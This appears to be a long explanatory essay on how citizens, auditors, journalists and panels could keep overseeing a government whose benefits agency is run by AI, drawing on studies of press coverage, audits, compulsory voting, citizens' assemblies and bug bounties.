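Some people become very skilled without expecting to earn anything. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, but millions of people still study the game. Chess is fun, a player finds out within an hour whether a plan worked, and a public rating gives status to those who improve. Amateur astronomers discover comets and track stars that change in brightness. Thomas Bopp didn't own a telescope and was using a friend's when he co-discovered Comet Hale–Bopp in 1995.

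Overseeing an institution doesn't require everyone to learn its work. If one person in 10,000 took up benefits law as a hobby, a country of 50 million would have 5,000 amateur experts. But amateurs need something to practise on. Amateur astronomers can look at the sky, while disability claims are private and no hospital would let a hobbyist examine patients. Benefits law is also less fun than chess and gives much slower feedback.

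Open-source software, which anyone may read and change, is a closer parallel because other people depend on it. Volunteers have built much of it, although many contributors are paid for the work or hope it will impress an employer. Dull but important upkeep can fall to very few people. For years, one volunteer maintained xz Utils, a compression tool that much of the internet's software relies on. He gradually shared control with a helpful contributor, who in 2024 used it to hide a way into other people's computers. Although the code was open to everyone, it took an unusually skilled and curious professional to notice the problem. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it while investigating why logins were taking about half a second too long.

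### Checking compared with doing

Judging a result can take much less skill than producing it. Anyone can check a finished sudoku, and a claimant can see that the agency has recorded "can walk" where the doctor wrote "can't walk". Checking is easy when a person can compare the result with something they can see, but much harder when the error is an omission. To confirm that a bowel contains no adenomas, a doctor has to search it again, which takes as much skill as the first search. Some errors are visible only to people who know the rules, which is why participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment caught far fewer of these than of simple copying errors.

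Chess also shows how checking becomes harder as machines improve. A club player can confirm that a computer's move is legal, but usually can't tell whether a strange move is brilliant or a mistake without using another computer. Hobbies may preserve human skill at its present level, but that won't be enough to judge work far beyond that level.

People also seem to learn how to check work by doing it. In Shen and Tamkin's quiz, the AI group fell furthest behind on questions about finding faults in code. During the tasks, the programmers without AI had run into a median of three errors, which they had to fix alone, compared with one for the AI group. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study in which people were more accurate while they had AI help, but their accuracy on new items right after using it fell over several weeks. It also warns that experiments like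 Shen and Tamkin's don't establish a lasting loss of skill.

Claimants could still notice wrong refusals without any training, as the pilots noticed that something was wrong with the altimeter. The ability to find the cause of an error is more likely to disappear when nobody handles claims for a living.

### What the law expects of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits. Under Article 14, suppliers must design these systems so that overseers can understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of their tendency to trust the system too much. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary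 competence, training and authority.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems like the benefits agency's, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), gives late technical standards as one reason. The standards bodies had missed two deadlines, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems. According to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Jordan Mills, 2026), the delay doesn't change the oversight duties. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes mostly cosmetic.

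Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that these policies assume abilities people don't have. Most of the research he reviews suggests that people can't reliably protect others from an algorithm's errors, biases or inflexibility. The policies can also do harm, because they make officials feel safe adopting a flawed system and let suppliers and policymakers avoid responsibility for it.

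Green's argument applies mainly to people who are supposed to catch an algorithm's mistakes as it makes them. Article 14 also requires a way to stop the system, which even a director who can't judge claims could use after a wave of complaints. But stopping the system helps only if someone else can decide claims in the meantime, and an agency with a few dozen staff couldn't decide a million a year even if they all knew how.

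Green proposes that agencies show that their human oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. The benefits agency could test its reviewers by giving them 200 old claims with known answers and counting the mistakes they catch. Former clerks might pass in 2027, but successors who had never decided a claim might not. The agency would have to repeat the test every few years with new claims, and it would need people who could still work out the right answers.

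## Does accountability suffer when most people stop watching?

Citizens may have fewer reasons to watch an AI-run government, and its officials may lose the motive or skill to check it. This harms accountability only if the people in charge then behave worse. To test this, researchers have studied places where people hear less about their politicians for reasons that have little to do with politics.

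### Politicians the press ignores

Politicians who get little press may be doing little, so comparing them with well-covered colleagues would be misleading. Snyder and Strömberg (2010), in *Press Coverage and Political Accountability*, used geography to avoid this problem. A newspaper writes more about a member of the US Congress when many of its readers live in that member's district. Newspaper markets and districts overlap closely in some places and poorly in others, mostly by accident.

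Where newspaper markets and congressional districts overlapped poorly, voters were less likely to recall their representative's name and less able to rate them. The representatives testified at fewer congressional hearings and voted with their party more often. Their areas also received less federal money, though that isn't clearly a loss to the country, since taxpayers in other districts would have helped pay for it.

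In *Press Coverage and Accountability in State Legislatures*, Myers (2025) applied the method to American state politics from 2000 to 2022. For each district, Myers multiplied each newspaper's share of sales there by the share of that paper's readers who lived in the district, then added up the results. In Wisconsin's 31st Senate district, the Eau Claire Leader-Telegram had 63 percent of sales, and 53 percent of its readers lived in the district, so it contributed 0.33 to the score. In the adjacent 10th district, two Minnesota papers had three quarters of sales, but nearly all their readers lived elsewhere, so together they contributed only 0.04.

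The table shows what happened when the score rose by 0.19, about two thirds of the gap between those two districts.

| Outcome | Typical level | Change with a better match |
|---|---|---|
| People who can name their state legislator | 10% | Up 2.9 points |
| Votes the legislator misses | 3.3% | Down 0.3 points |
| Bills the legislator sponsors | About 30 | Up by about two |
| Presidential voters who skip the legislative race | 4% | Down 0.6 points |
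| Extra vote share from already holding the seat | 4 points | Up 1 point |

People in well-matched districts knew no more than others about which party controlled each chamber, so they probably weren't just more interested in politics. The changes in conduct are small, and sponsoring more bills doesn't necessarily mean writing good ones. Coverage also made sitting legislators harder to beat, either because voters rewarded their extra work or because they preferred a familiar name.

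Even with better press coverage, almost nine in ten people couldn't name their legislator, yet legislators still attended more votes in the legislature. Politicians may therefore respond to the press even when most voters aren't paying attention.

### When a newspaper closes

Nearly three American newspapers closed each week in the year to October 2026, leaving 238 counties with no local source of news, according to the Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026). Earlier closures let researchers study how governments behave after they lose a regular observer.

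Gao, Lee and Murphy (2020), in *Financing dies in darkness?*, studied what local governments pay to borrow, since lenders charge more when they expect waste or default. After a local newspaper closed, the interest rate on new bonds rose by 0.055 percentage points, and by 0.106 points on bonds repaid from the income of a particular project, where officials can misuse money more easily. They calculated that an extra 0.1 points costs $650,000 on an average issue of $65 million. At that rate, the average increase of 0.055 points costs about $360,000.

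A failing local economy could both close a newspaper and worry lenders, so the researchers checked in several ways whether the closures themselves raised borrowing rates. Rates rose by 0.073 percentage points more in counties that lost a paper than in similar neighbouring counties that had their own. Losing a paper raised rates by 0.103 points in counties with few papers but made no clear difference in counties with many. The researchers also looked at closures caused by the spread of Craigslist, a website that took classified advertising away from newspapers. Those closures raised rates by 0.04 to 0.06 points.

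After a closure, the county government's deficit also grew by about $53 per resident, and its share of all wages in the county rose by 1.3 percentage points. But part of the higher interest probably reflects lenders' ignorance rather than worse government, because bond prices also became more scattered, a sign that traders knew less about what the bonds were worth.

The evidence on corruption is harder to interpret. Matherly and Greenwood (2023) studied American court districts that lost a major daily paper. Greenwood reports in CJR's *When Local Newspapers Die, Corruption Festers* (2025) that federal corruption charges rose by 6.9 percent after 65 such closures, and that new online outlets did not offset the increase. Usher and Kim-Leffingwell (2024), in *How Loud Does the Watchdog Bark?*, found no significant link between newspaper employment and corruption prosecutions. They did find that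 prosecutions rose after a nonprofit news outlet opened, and took this as a sign that reporters were doing their job.

One pair of researchers thus treats more charges as a sign of more corruption, while the other treats them as a sign of better scrutiny. Both pairs could be right, because a charge requires an official who broke the law and somebody who caught them. A new outlet may help prosecutors find existing corruption. A closure should make corruption harder to find, so if charges rise anyway, officials are probably breaking the law more often.

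*As local newspapers disappear, police accountability suffers* (Richter, 2026) describes a study by Joshua Khavis and two colleagues that found a less visible change in police and death records. After a newspaper closed, police classified more rape reports as unfounded, and officials attributed more deaths to suicide and fewer to homicide. Overall crime and death rates didn't change. The researchers compared totals without reopening individual cases, so they can't show that any particular death was misclassified. But if officials did change how they recorded cases, the published figures would have made the county look safer than it was.

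A British government study, *Local news provision and local public service performance* (Alma Economics, 2026), found little evidence that English councils perform better where there are more local news outlets. Of 50 statistical tests, two linked more outlets with clearly better services and four with worse ones. Chance alone would produce about five such links at the study's significance threshold. Changes in newspaper circulation between 2017 and 2022 didn't predict changes in performance either.

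These tests are weak evidence that scrutiny doesn't matter. They measured the number of outlets rather than what the outlets reported, and some combined measures of performance covered only 60 to 150 councils. The researchers also suggest that a newspaper may work like a scarecrow, deterring bad conduct just by being there. One council official told them that councillors respond to the front page of the local daily, which has "a massive, outsized influence on our behaviour" despite its small readership. An editor described a council leader warning colleagues that reporters were in the room, after which meetings became more civil. If that is typical, one reporter can have some of the effect of a large audience, at least while councillors believe that an audience could form.

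### Giving voters the facts

Press coverage affects many things at once, so researchers have also tested what happens when people receive specific facts about their politicians. In 2003 Brazil's federal government began choosing municipalities by lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan compared towns whose audits came out before the 2004 mayoral elections with those whose audits came out after. Where auditors had reported two violations, publishing them before the vote cut the mayor's chance of re-election by about 7 percentage points. The effect was larger in towns with a local radio station, where honest mayors gained votes.

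The prospect of facing voters also seems to affect how mayors behave. In a 2011 article, the same economists found that mayors who could stand again stole about 27 percent less than mayors in their final term.

These results encouraged others to expect large effects from informing voters. In the Metaketa project, research teams agreed in advance on similar experiments and a joint analysis, which made it harder to publish only the successes. Before elections in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso, Mexico and Uganda, they told voters how well their politicians had performed. Thad Dunning and colleagues reported in 2019 that, on average, the information had almost no effect on how people voted, whether it was better or worse than voters had expected.

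The Brazilian team gave voters flyers that showed whether state auditors had approved or rejected the mayor's accounts. People said they would vote against an imaginary mayor whose accounts had been rejected, but they didn't vote against their own mayor when they learned the same about him. They may have cared more about jobs, clinics or party loyalty, or doubted that the other candidate was any more honest.

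How people heard the news could explain part of the difference. A radio report reaches a whole town, so listeners know that their neighbours have heard it too, and rival candidates can campaign on it, whereas a person who gets a flyer may learn something the neighbours don't know. José Ramón Enríquez and co-authors tested this in Mexico's 2018 elections with Facebook advertisements about misspent municipal money. Parties with clean records gained votes, and the effect was larger where the advertisements targeted 80 percent of a municipality's voters rather than 20 percent.

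The effect of information also depends on who else receives it. Alex Armand and co-authors ran an experiment in 206 communities in northern Mozambique, where companies had discovered a huge gas field offshore. In some communities they told only the local leader about the expected money. In others they also told ordinary residents, and in some of these the residents met to discuss how to use the money. When only leaders knew, they did more to capture the benefits for themselves. When residents knew too, they organized more, demanded more of their leaders and experienced less violence. The researchers measured this with surveys, games and conflict records before much gas money had arrived, so they couldn't test whether officials later spent it well.

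For the benefits agency, this suggests that an audit of wrongful refusals will do more if claimants hear about it together than if each gets a private letter. An audit that only the director sees might even do harm, by showing the director which problems to hide.

### Auditors and neighbours

In Benjamin Olken's road experiment in Indonesia, government audits reduced missing spending. The experiment also tested whether villagers could do the auditors' job. In some villages, organizers handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials had to account for the money. Some villagers also received anonymous comment forms. To estimate how much money had gone missing, engineers dug samples from the finished roads and worked out roughly what the materials should have cost.

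The invitations brought more villagers to the meetings, and more of them spoke, but the total amount of missing money barely changed. The invitations reduced theft from wages but not from materials. A labourer knows when his own pay is short, but each resident loses very little when a truckload of gravel goes missing. Comment forms worked better when schools distributed them than when neighbourhood heads did, perhaps because the heads gave them to their friends.

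The result favours professional auditors, but it doesn't show that they can hold officials accountable without public attention. The auditors were to read out their findings at an open village meeting, so officials risked shame as well as prosecution. Audits also led project officials to give more of the jobs to their relatives.

Later work from Brazil suggests that courts may matter more than voters. Eric Avis, Ferraz and Finan found in 2018 that towns audited in the past had about 8 percent less corruption when auditors returned. They attributed most of this to fear of legal penalties rather than of losing an election. A country with independent auditors and prosecutors could therefore deter much theft even if most citizens paid no attention. But politicians control the auditors' budget, and they have less reason to protect it if voters wouldn't notice a cut.

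In the benefits agency, an underpaid claimant is like the labourer, and an inflated contract with the AI supplier is like the missing gravel. Claimants can help find errors in their own cases, but only auditors are likely to find the inflated contract.

### Fire alarms

Some political scientists think most people never needed to watch closely. In 1984 Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz compared two ways for Congress to control government agencies. In "police patrols," Congress examines a sample of an agency's decisions for signs of trouble. With "fire alarms," it sets up rules that let citizens and interest groups see decisions, challenge them and complain to Congress. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators sensibly prefer fire alarms, because most of the time spent on patrols goes to decisions that harm nobody, while a complaint leads them to an unhappy voter they can help.

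Michael Schudson made a related argument in *The Good Citizen* (1998). He thought it unreasonable to expect every citizen to be well informed about everything. His "monitorial citizen" scans the news for signs of trouble and acts when something looks wrong, as parents at a swimming pool keep an eye on their children. On this view, a country can tolerate a lot of rational ignorance as long as people start paying attention when they need to.

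The people who seem inactive must still be able to act, and somebody has to raise the alarm. That person must recognize the harm, be able to prove it, and reach someone with the power to stop it. The official who receives the complaint must also have something to fear from ignoring it.

All but the last of these were in place for years in Britain's Post Office scandal. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, many of them on evidence from a faulty accounting system called Horizon. The victims knew they hadn't stolen anything. The magazine Computer Weekly published some of their stories in 2009, and in 2019 a High Court judge found that the system had contained serious errors. Yet most of the convictions still stood in January 2024, when a television drama brought the story to millions of viewers. By the end of May, Parliament had passed a law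 that overturned hundreds of them at once.

Specialist reporters, campaigners and a judge had all raised the alarm, but the government moved quickly only after a large audience became angry. Most viewers had paid little attention before, so the case supports Schudson's view that an inattentive public can become engaged. It also shows how much harm can build up before that happens.

False alarms are also a danger, because people who hear an alarm every day learn to ignore it. When the political scientist John Zaller proposed in 2003 that news should work like a burglar alarm, Lance Bennett objected that journalists already sound the alarm constantly over trivial matters.

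Someone also has to pay for the reporting that alerts people to problems. Strömberg's *Media Coverage and Political Accountability* explains that private companies may supply too little news because people benefit from a newspaper that keeps the council honest even if they never buy it. *Dark deserts* (Posner, Ferdman and Cuillier, 2025) points out that the organizations that helped reporters obtain evidence are shrinking as well. An association of newspaper editors that had helped to pass America's freedom of information law closed in 2024.

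A small newsroom can still expose serious wrongdoing. The nonprofit site Mississippi Today uncovered a $77 million welfare scandal involving a former governor, according to *Public corruption prosecutions rise where nonprofit news outlets flourish, research finds*, from The Journalist's Resource. Nonprofit outlets like it have an average of five staff. AI abundance would not remove the need for these journalists, though it might change who pays them or let AI systems flag some of the problems.

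### When better-informed voters get worse government

More attention doesn't always improve government. In 2014, Scott Ashworth and Ethan Bueno de Mesquita used a series of mathematical models to show that politicians change their behaviour when voters become better informed or more rational, sometimes in ways that leave voters worse off.

Suppose voters can't see how capable a minister is, so they judge by results and re-elect ministers who have a good year. Hard work raises the chance of a good year from 50 to 70 percent, so it raises the chance of keeping the job by 20 percentage points. Now suppose a trustworthy rating of every minister's ability becomes public, and voters use it instead of results. They choose more capable ministers, but hard work no longer affects re-election, so ministers do less of it. Voters are worse off if the lost effort matters more than the gain in ability.

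The example depends on what voters learn. A published count of the benefits agency's wrongful refusals would have the opposite effect, because a minister could lower it by working harder. The models are therefore a reason to be careful about what people watch, but only a weak reason to want them to watch less.

Attention can also push officials to please voters who are mistaken. Claire Lim, James Snyder and David Strömberg studied newspaper coverage of American state judges, in work summarized by the American Economic Association. American voters tend to think that criminal sentences are too lenient. Judges who were elected without a party label gave longer sentences for violent crimes in places where newspapers covered the judges more. Those judges were more accountable, but their longer sentences were fairer only if the voters were right.

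A minister who expects headlines about benefit fraud, but not about wrongful refusals, might likewise tell the agency to refuse every doubtful claim.

### Does inattention feed on itself?

When people stop watching politics, it may become duller and less competitive, which gives others less reason to watch. The Cincinnati Post, the city's second newspaper, closed at the end of 2007. *Research on Local News*, by the campaign group Rebuild Local News, cites a study that found fewer candidates then ran for office, incumbents won more often and turnout fell. The economists who did the study warned that their estimates were imprecise. The Journalist's Resource reports that Meghan Rubado and Jay Jennings found a similar pattern in 246 California mayoral elections, where fewer people ran in cities whose newspapers had severely cut their staff.

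These studies suggest that less coverage weakens elections, but they don't show that weaker elections reduce coverage further. Newspapers closed mostly because they lost advertising, which had little to do with how competitive mayoral races were. Attention may therefore settle at a low level instead of falling towards zero.

Public inattention can also end suddenly. In 2005, fewer than 400 people voted in a special election in Bell, a poor city of about 36,000 near Los Angeles. They approved a charter that freed the city council from state limits on its members' pay. By 2010 the city manager was earning almost $800,000 a year. Two Los Angeles Times reporters discovered this while looking into a neighbouring town. Within days angry residents filled council meetings, and within weeks the manager had resigned. The next spring, about 95 percent of voters chose to remove the council members on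 the recall ballot. The manager later went to prison.

Bell's residents were still able to respond after five years of neglect. But they had several advantages that claimants at an AI-run agency might lack. A large newspaper still covered the area, the salaries were in public records, and anyone could see that an $800,000 salary was too high. The law also let voters remove the council before its term ended.

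Recovery would be much harder if neglect had destroyed something people needed in order to respond. An agency can't replace lost clerks in a day, the way voters can replace a council. The government might then replace a minister after a scandal while the same system went on deciding claims.

### Which failures would stay silent

People in an AI-run state would notice some service failures immediately, but others could go unnoticed for years. The examples below are inferences from the evidence above.

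| What goes wrong | Who could notice | When the alarm would probably sound |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit payments stop for everyone | Every recipient | The same day |
| The system misreads handwritten doctors' letters | Each claimant, but only in their own case | When somebody compares cases |
| The system never tells eligible people about a benefit | Almost nobody | When an auditor checks who isn't claiming |
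| The supplier charges too much | A few people at the supplier and the agency | After an audit, or when an insider talks |
| The system approves unsafe bridge repairs | An engineer who examines the bridge | At an inspection, or when the bridge fails |
| The system records homicides as suicides | Relatives, or a doctor who knew the case | When somebody rechecks the original records |

When a failure quickly hurts many people who know what they should have received, they raise the alarm without being prompted. Even people with no strong interest in politics will complain if their money doesn't arrive. This part of oversight would therefore suffer little if most people stopped watching, as long as somebody answers the complaints.

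Wrongful refusals fall in between. All 2,000 claimants have reason to complain, but the pattern is visible only once an advice centre, a reporter or a claimants' group collects the cases, which may take only a few people.

Nobody outside the institution would complain about the inflated contract or the benefit that people never heard of, because the people who lose out wouldn't know it. Human-run agencies have the same weakness, though more people could witness the failure. Rising wealth would make these failures even less noticeable, as windfalls seem to have done in Brazil.

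False official records are especially harmful because other overseers depend on them. Voters, reporters and legislators can't respond to a rise in homicides that doesn't appear in the official figures, however closely they read the figures. If the same AI system decided cases and produced the statistics about them, one fault could both cause harm and hide it. To detect the fault, auditors would have to examine the original evidence, such as letters, bodies or bridges.

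Ministers under pressure will tend to send auditors to services that people already complain about. The case for random audits is strongest where nobody complains, but a public that reacts only to alarms will seldom ask for them there.

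## What could give people a reason to keep watching?

Governments could try to give people new reasons to look for failures that nobody complains about. They could pay people to take part, fine them for staying away, or give a few people enough power to make the effort worthwhile. They could also reward people who find faults, give everyone a share of the AI revenue, or make watching an honour. There is some experience with each of these, but all of it comes from places where most adults still had to work.

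### Paying people to attend

In ancient Athens, any adult male citizen could speak and vote in the assembly, which met about 40 times a year. In the fifth century BC the city seems to have had trouble filling the assembly. According to an ancient commentator, officials herded people out of the marketplace with a rope covered in red dye and fined anyone who had dye on them. Soon after 400 BC the city started paying people to come instead. The payment began at one obol and soon rose to three. By the 320s it was six obols for an ordinary meeting and nine for a principal one, as Aristotle records in *The Athenian Constitution*.

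*How Many Athenians Attended the Ecclesia?* (Hansen, 1976) estimates attendance at the Athenian assembly from a law on granting citizenship to foreigners, because no attendance lists survive. A grant became valid only if at least 6,000 people voted on it at the next meeting. Athenians made such grants often, so 6,000 must have been a normal attendance in the fourth century BC. That was between a quarter and a third of the 21,000 citizens Hansen assumed for the end of the century. In the fifth century, the assembly's meeting place, the Pnyx, had room for at most one in seven of about 43,000 citizens. Hansen thinks pay for attending is the most reasonable explanation for the difference.

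The evidence is weaker than it looks. Hansen later estimated that there were about 30,000 citizens, which lowers the fourth-century share to one in five. The older Pnyx also held 6,000, so the share could have risen mainly because Athens had fewer citizens. *The Rates of Jury Pay and Assembly Pay in Fourth-Century Athens* (2021) links the highest fees to a political wish to fill an enlarged Pnyx as a grand display of democracy. By then the fee more than made up for most people's time. Jurors' pay stayed at three obols a day despite inflation, yet the courts found enough volunteers, probably men whose grown children could do the work at home. If AI made most work unnecessary, most people would also give up little work to serve as overseers, so modest pay might be enough.

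In the 320s BC, Athens spent about 45 talents a year paying 6,000 people to attend each Assembly meeting, and Hansen counts this among the city's largest expenses. The pay got people to attend, but nobody knows how closely they listened.

Governments sometimes set up citizens' assemblies, in which people chosen by lot study an issue and recommend what to do. British Columbia paid the 160 members of its 2004 assembly on electoral reform C$150 a day. The work took most of a year, but only one member dropped out, and attendance was nearly perfect. Britain's climate assembly of 2020 paid £150 a weekend, and France's climate convention of 2019–20 paid about €86 a day, the rate for jurors. Members of these assemblies had already agreed to serve, so their attendance is weak evidence of how the public would respond to the same offer. When the British organizers wrote to 30,000 households, only about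 1,750 people volunteered.

Payment can also weaken people's sense of duty, an effect economists call crowding out. In 1993 Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked Swiss residents whether they would accept a nuclear waste store in their community. Just over half said yes. When the researchers added that the state would compensate residents, only a quarter did. In an experiment that Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini published in 2000, Israeli pupils went door to door collecting for charity. Unpaid groups collected 239 shekels on average, groups promised 1 percent of the takings collected 154, and groups promised 10 percent collected 219.

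Other evidence is more favourable to pay. In a 2013 review of field studies, Nicola Lacetera and colleagues found that 18 of 19 rewards for giving blood increased donations. Very small payments seem to carry the most risk, because they turn a duty into a badly paid job. A proper daily fee for serving on a panel is probably safer than a few cents for each audit report someone reads, though it would still motivate people less if they were already financially comfortable.

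### Making everyone vote

A state can compel people to take part with very little effort. Fewer than 60 percent of registered Australians voted in the 1922 national election. Parliament made voting compulsory in 1924, and turnout the next year was 91 percent. The fine for missing a national election today is only A$20.

Compulsory voting could give people a reason to learn what they are voting on, since they have to turn up anyway. Brazil is a good place to test this because voting there is optional at 16 and 17 and compulsory from 18. Fernanda Leite Lopez de Leon and Renata Rizzi compared students close to that age limit and found that compulsion raised turnout without making them better informed. Raphael Bruce and Rafael Costa Lima did find that it made Brazilians more likely to watch the main television news, which may inform them a little by accident.

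Two North American experiments imitated compulsion by paying people $25 only if they voted. Peter Loewen, Henry Milner and Bruce Hicks found that the payment hardly increased what students in Quebec learned, but Victoria Shineman found that it made people in San Francisco more knowledgeable about a city election. Together, these studies suggest that compulsion has a small effect on knowledge at best. Downs would expect this, because a fine makes staying at home more expensive but doesn't raise the tiny chance of casting the deciding vote. About 5 percent of Australian voters hand in a ballot that doesn't count, some of them on purpose.

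Compulsory voting does more to make politicians need ordinary people than to make people keep watching. Anthony Fowler estimated that it raised the Australian Labor Party's vote share by 7 to 10 percentage points, because many of the people it brought to the polls were working class. If AI abundance made large groups stop voting, ministers could safely ignore them, and a small fine for not voting would prevent that. But a minister who needs the votes of disability claimants still won't hear about 2,000 misread letters unless somebody finds them.

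### Giving a few people more power

A person has more reason to study a question when they have more influence over the decision. Suppose a decision about the benefits agency is worth $1,000 to a voter. In a national election where one vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the outcome, studying the question is worth at most a hundredth of a cent.

Now suppose a panel of 100 people decides, with 51 votes needed to pass a proposal. A member's vote is decisive when exactly 50 of the other 99 vote in favour. If each of them is equally likely to vote either way, this happens about 8 percent of the time, so the member's vote is worth $80. If each is 60 percent likely to vote in favour, the chance falls to 1.3 percent, and the vote is worth $13. These sums still wouldn't pay for a week of reading, but they are more than 100,000 times larger than the voter's, and they don't include the value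 of being able to persuade other members. In Matějka and Tabellini's model, learning about the agency would seem about 13 times as hard to a member of an evenly divided panel as it would if their vote were certain to decide the matter. For the voter, it would seem ten million times as hard.

Juries already work this way. Courts can legally require people to serve, so they can pay them badly. Daily pay for American federal jurors stayed the same for the 28 years before 2018. Serving may also have lasting effects. John Gastil and colleagues matched American court records with voting records and found that people who had seldom voted before were somewhat more likely to vote after deliberating in a criminal trial.

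A permanent body can do more routine watching than a jury that disbands after one case. Since 2019, the parliament of Belgium's German-speaking community has worked with a council of 24 citizens drawn by lot. The council chooses topics for larger citizens' assemblies and then checks what politicians do with their recommendations. A minister has little reason to pay for random audits of a benefits agency, but a panel like this council could order them.

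The panel needs real power, because the calculation above no longer holds if a government can ignore the vote. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's climate convention "without filter". His government then dropped or weakened many of the 149 proposals, and in early 2021 the members gave its response an average of 3.3 out of 10. Geoff Mulgan and Alex Fischer's *Work in Progress* (Demos, 2026), which looks at more than 50 democratic innovations in over 25 countries, traces political disengagement partly to systems that fail to listen. An assembly without power could easily make that disengagement worse.

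Panels have other weaknesses. Civil servants usually choose the experts and write the briefing papers, so they can steer members who know little about the subject. Voters can't remove a panel that does badly. If a panel controls a large contract, the supplier has only 51 people to win over, which is a reason to keep terms short.

Everyone outside the panel has as little reason to watch as before. A country with 40 million adults would have to call about 670,000 people a year, enough for 6,700 panels, to give each adult one turn in a lifetime. If each person served 20 days at $200 a day, pay would total about $2.7 billion a year, or $67 per adult. A rich country could easily afford that, but finding 6,700 decisions a year that governments were willing to hand over would be harder.

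### Rewards for finding faults

A reward could make it worth a claimant's time to find out whether the agency has misread other people's letters too. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects from offenders if their information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. Software companies offer "bug bounties" to outsiders who report security flaws privately.

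| Programme | Year | Total paid | People paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC whistleblower awards | Fiscal 2025 | Over $60 million | 48 |
| SEC whistleblower awards | Fiscal 2026 | Over $158 million | 65 |
| Google bug bounties | 2024 | $11.8 million | 660 |
| Google bug bounties | 2025 | $17.1 million | 747 |

The SEC figures come from the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) and, for the later year, Smoak's *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (2026). The Google figures come from heise online's *Google: $17.1 million paid out in bug bounty program 2025*. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* calls the 2025 total a record.

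There is reasonable evidence that large rewards encourage people to reveal what they know. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at big American companies. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, compared with 14 percent in other industries. The government is a major customer in health care, and people who report fraud against it can claim part of the money recovered. Health care may differ in other ways, but the gap is large.

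Rewards also attract people with nothing useful to report. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, and two individuals sent about 12,000 of them. The agency barred five people from the programme over frivolous claims for awards. Someone has to read all these tips, and AI has made them much easier to write.

curl, a free program that transfers data between computers, shows how far this can go. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they soon stopped admitting it. Banned reporters could open new accounts the next day, and public shaming helped only a little, according to LWN, a news site about open-source software. The project ended its bounty at the start of February 2026. By April, Stenberg reported in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), the junk was no longer a problem. Reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, and 15 to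 16 percent of them identified real security flaws, at least as high a share as before the AI flood.

The better results may owe more to improved AI tools than to the end of payment, but money probably does attract some of the junk reports. Google was still paying for reports that autumn and still getting junk. On October 1, it stopped accepting reports of product flaws in its open-source software because most automated submissions were invalid, as Markovic (2026) reported in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*. GitHub, which hosts software projects, had split its bounty into public and private schemes in July after a similar flood of reports, according to Hale (2026) in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*.

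If a valid report earns $1,000 and an AI-written one costs $1 to produce, sending reports is profitable even if only one in 500 is valid, since each earns $2 on average. If rejecting a report takes $100 of a reviewer's time, the agency spends about $50,000 to find each valid report. A $20 deposit, which senders lose if the report is worthless, would turn their average profit of $1 into a loss of about $19. Someone with an even chance of being right would still expect to gain $490. But a deposit would discourage some poor claimants, so the agency would have to waive it for people reporting errors in their own cases.

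curl's later experience also shows that good reports can be a burden. In May Stenberg wrote that the team was getting more than one a day, mostly detailed and credible, and that his wife had become worried about his working hours, as quoted by Willison (2026), in *The pressure*. Finding faults is useful only as fast as somebody can fix them.

If each of the 2,000 claims the benefits agency refused is worth $12,000 a year, claimants are losing $24 million a year. A $100,000 bounty for spotting the pattern would cost less than half a percent of that, and an advice centre could fund itself with such rewards. The SEC's model would need changes to work here, because wrongful refusals save the agency money and lead to no penalty that could fund a reward. It would suit the supplier's inflated contract much better.

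Rewards can also tempt people to let a fault grow before reporting it. In fiscal 2025, the SEC reduced eight awards because the whistleblowers had unreasonably delayed reporting, and four more because the whistleblowers had taken part in the wrongdoing or profited from it. Under AI abundance, prize money might attract fewer people, but insiders who didn't need their jobs would also risk less by speaking out. The bigger difficulty is that an agency with a few dozen staff has very few insiders.

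### A share of the AI revenue

Taxes on wages can't fund a state where hardly anyone earns them. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, use a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that taxes on labour could raise:

maximum revenue as a share of the economy = L / (1 + e × L)

L is labour's share of national income, and e measures how much taxable work shrinks as taxes rise. If e is 0.5 and L is 60 percent, the maximum is 46 percent of the economy. If L falls to 10 percent, the maximum is under 10 percent.

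Irwin and colleagues propose researching a token tax to fill part of the gap. Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and AI companies often charge by the token. At a rate of 10 percent, a company would owe the government 10 cents for every $1 it billed a customer. The tax would apply where people use the AI, so countries without AI companies would collect money too, and it would exempt services that one business sells to another. Because companies could misreport how many tokens they sold, the firms that own the computers would check the count from outside. If that failed, they would charge a standard rate, and as a last resort they would inspect the model's inner workings. People who ran models on their own machines would be harder to tax.

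The idea has some support in the AI industry. Dario Amodei suggested in May 2025 that about 3 percent of the revenue from using AI models could go to the government for redistribution. That October, Anthropic published a list of policy ideas from economists that included token taxes and national funds with stakes in AI companies.

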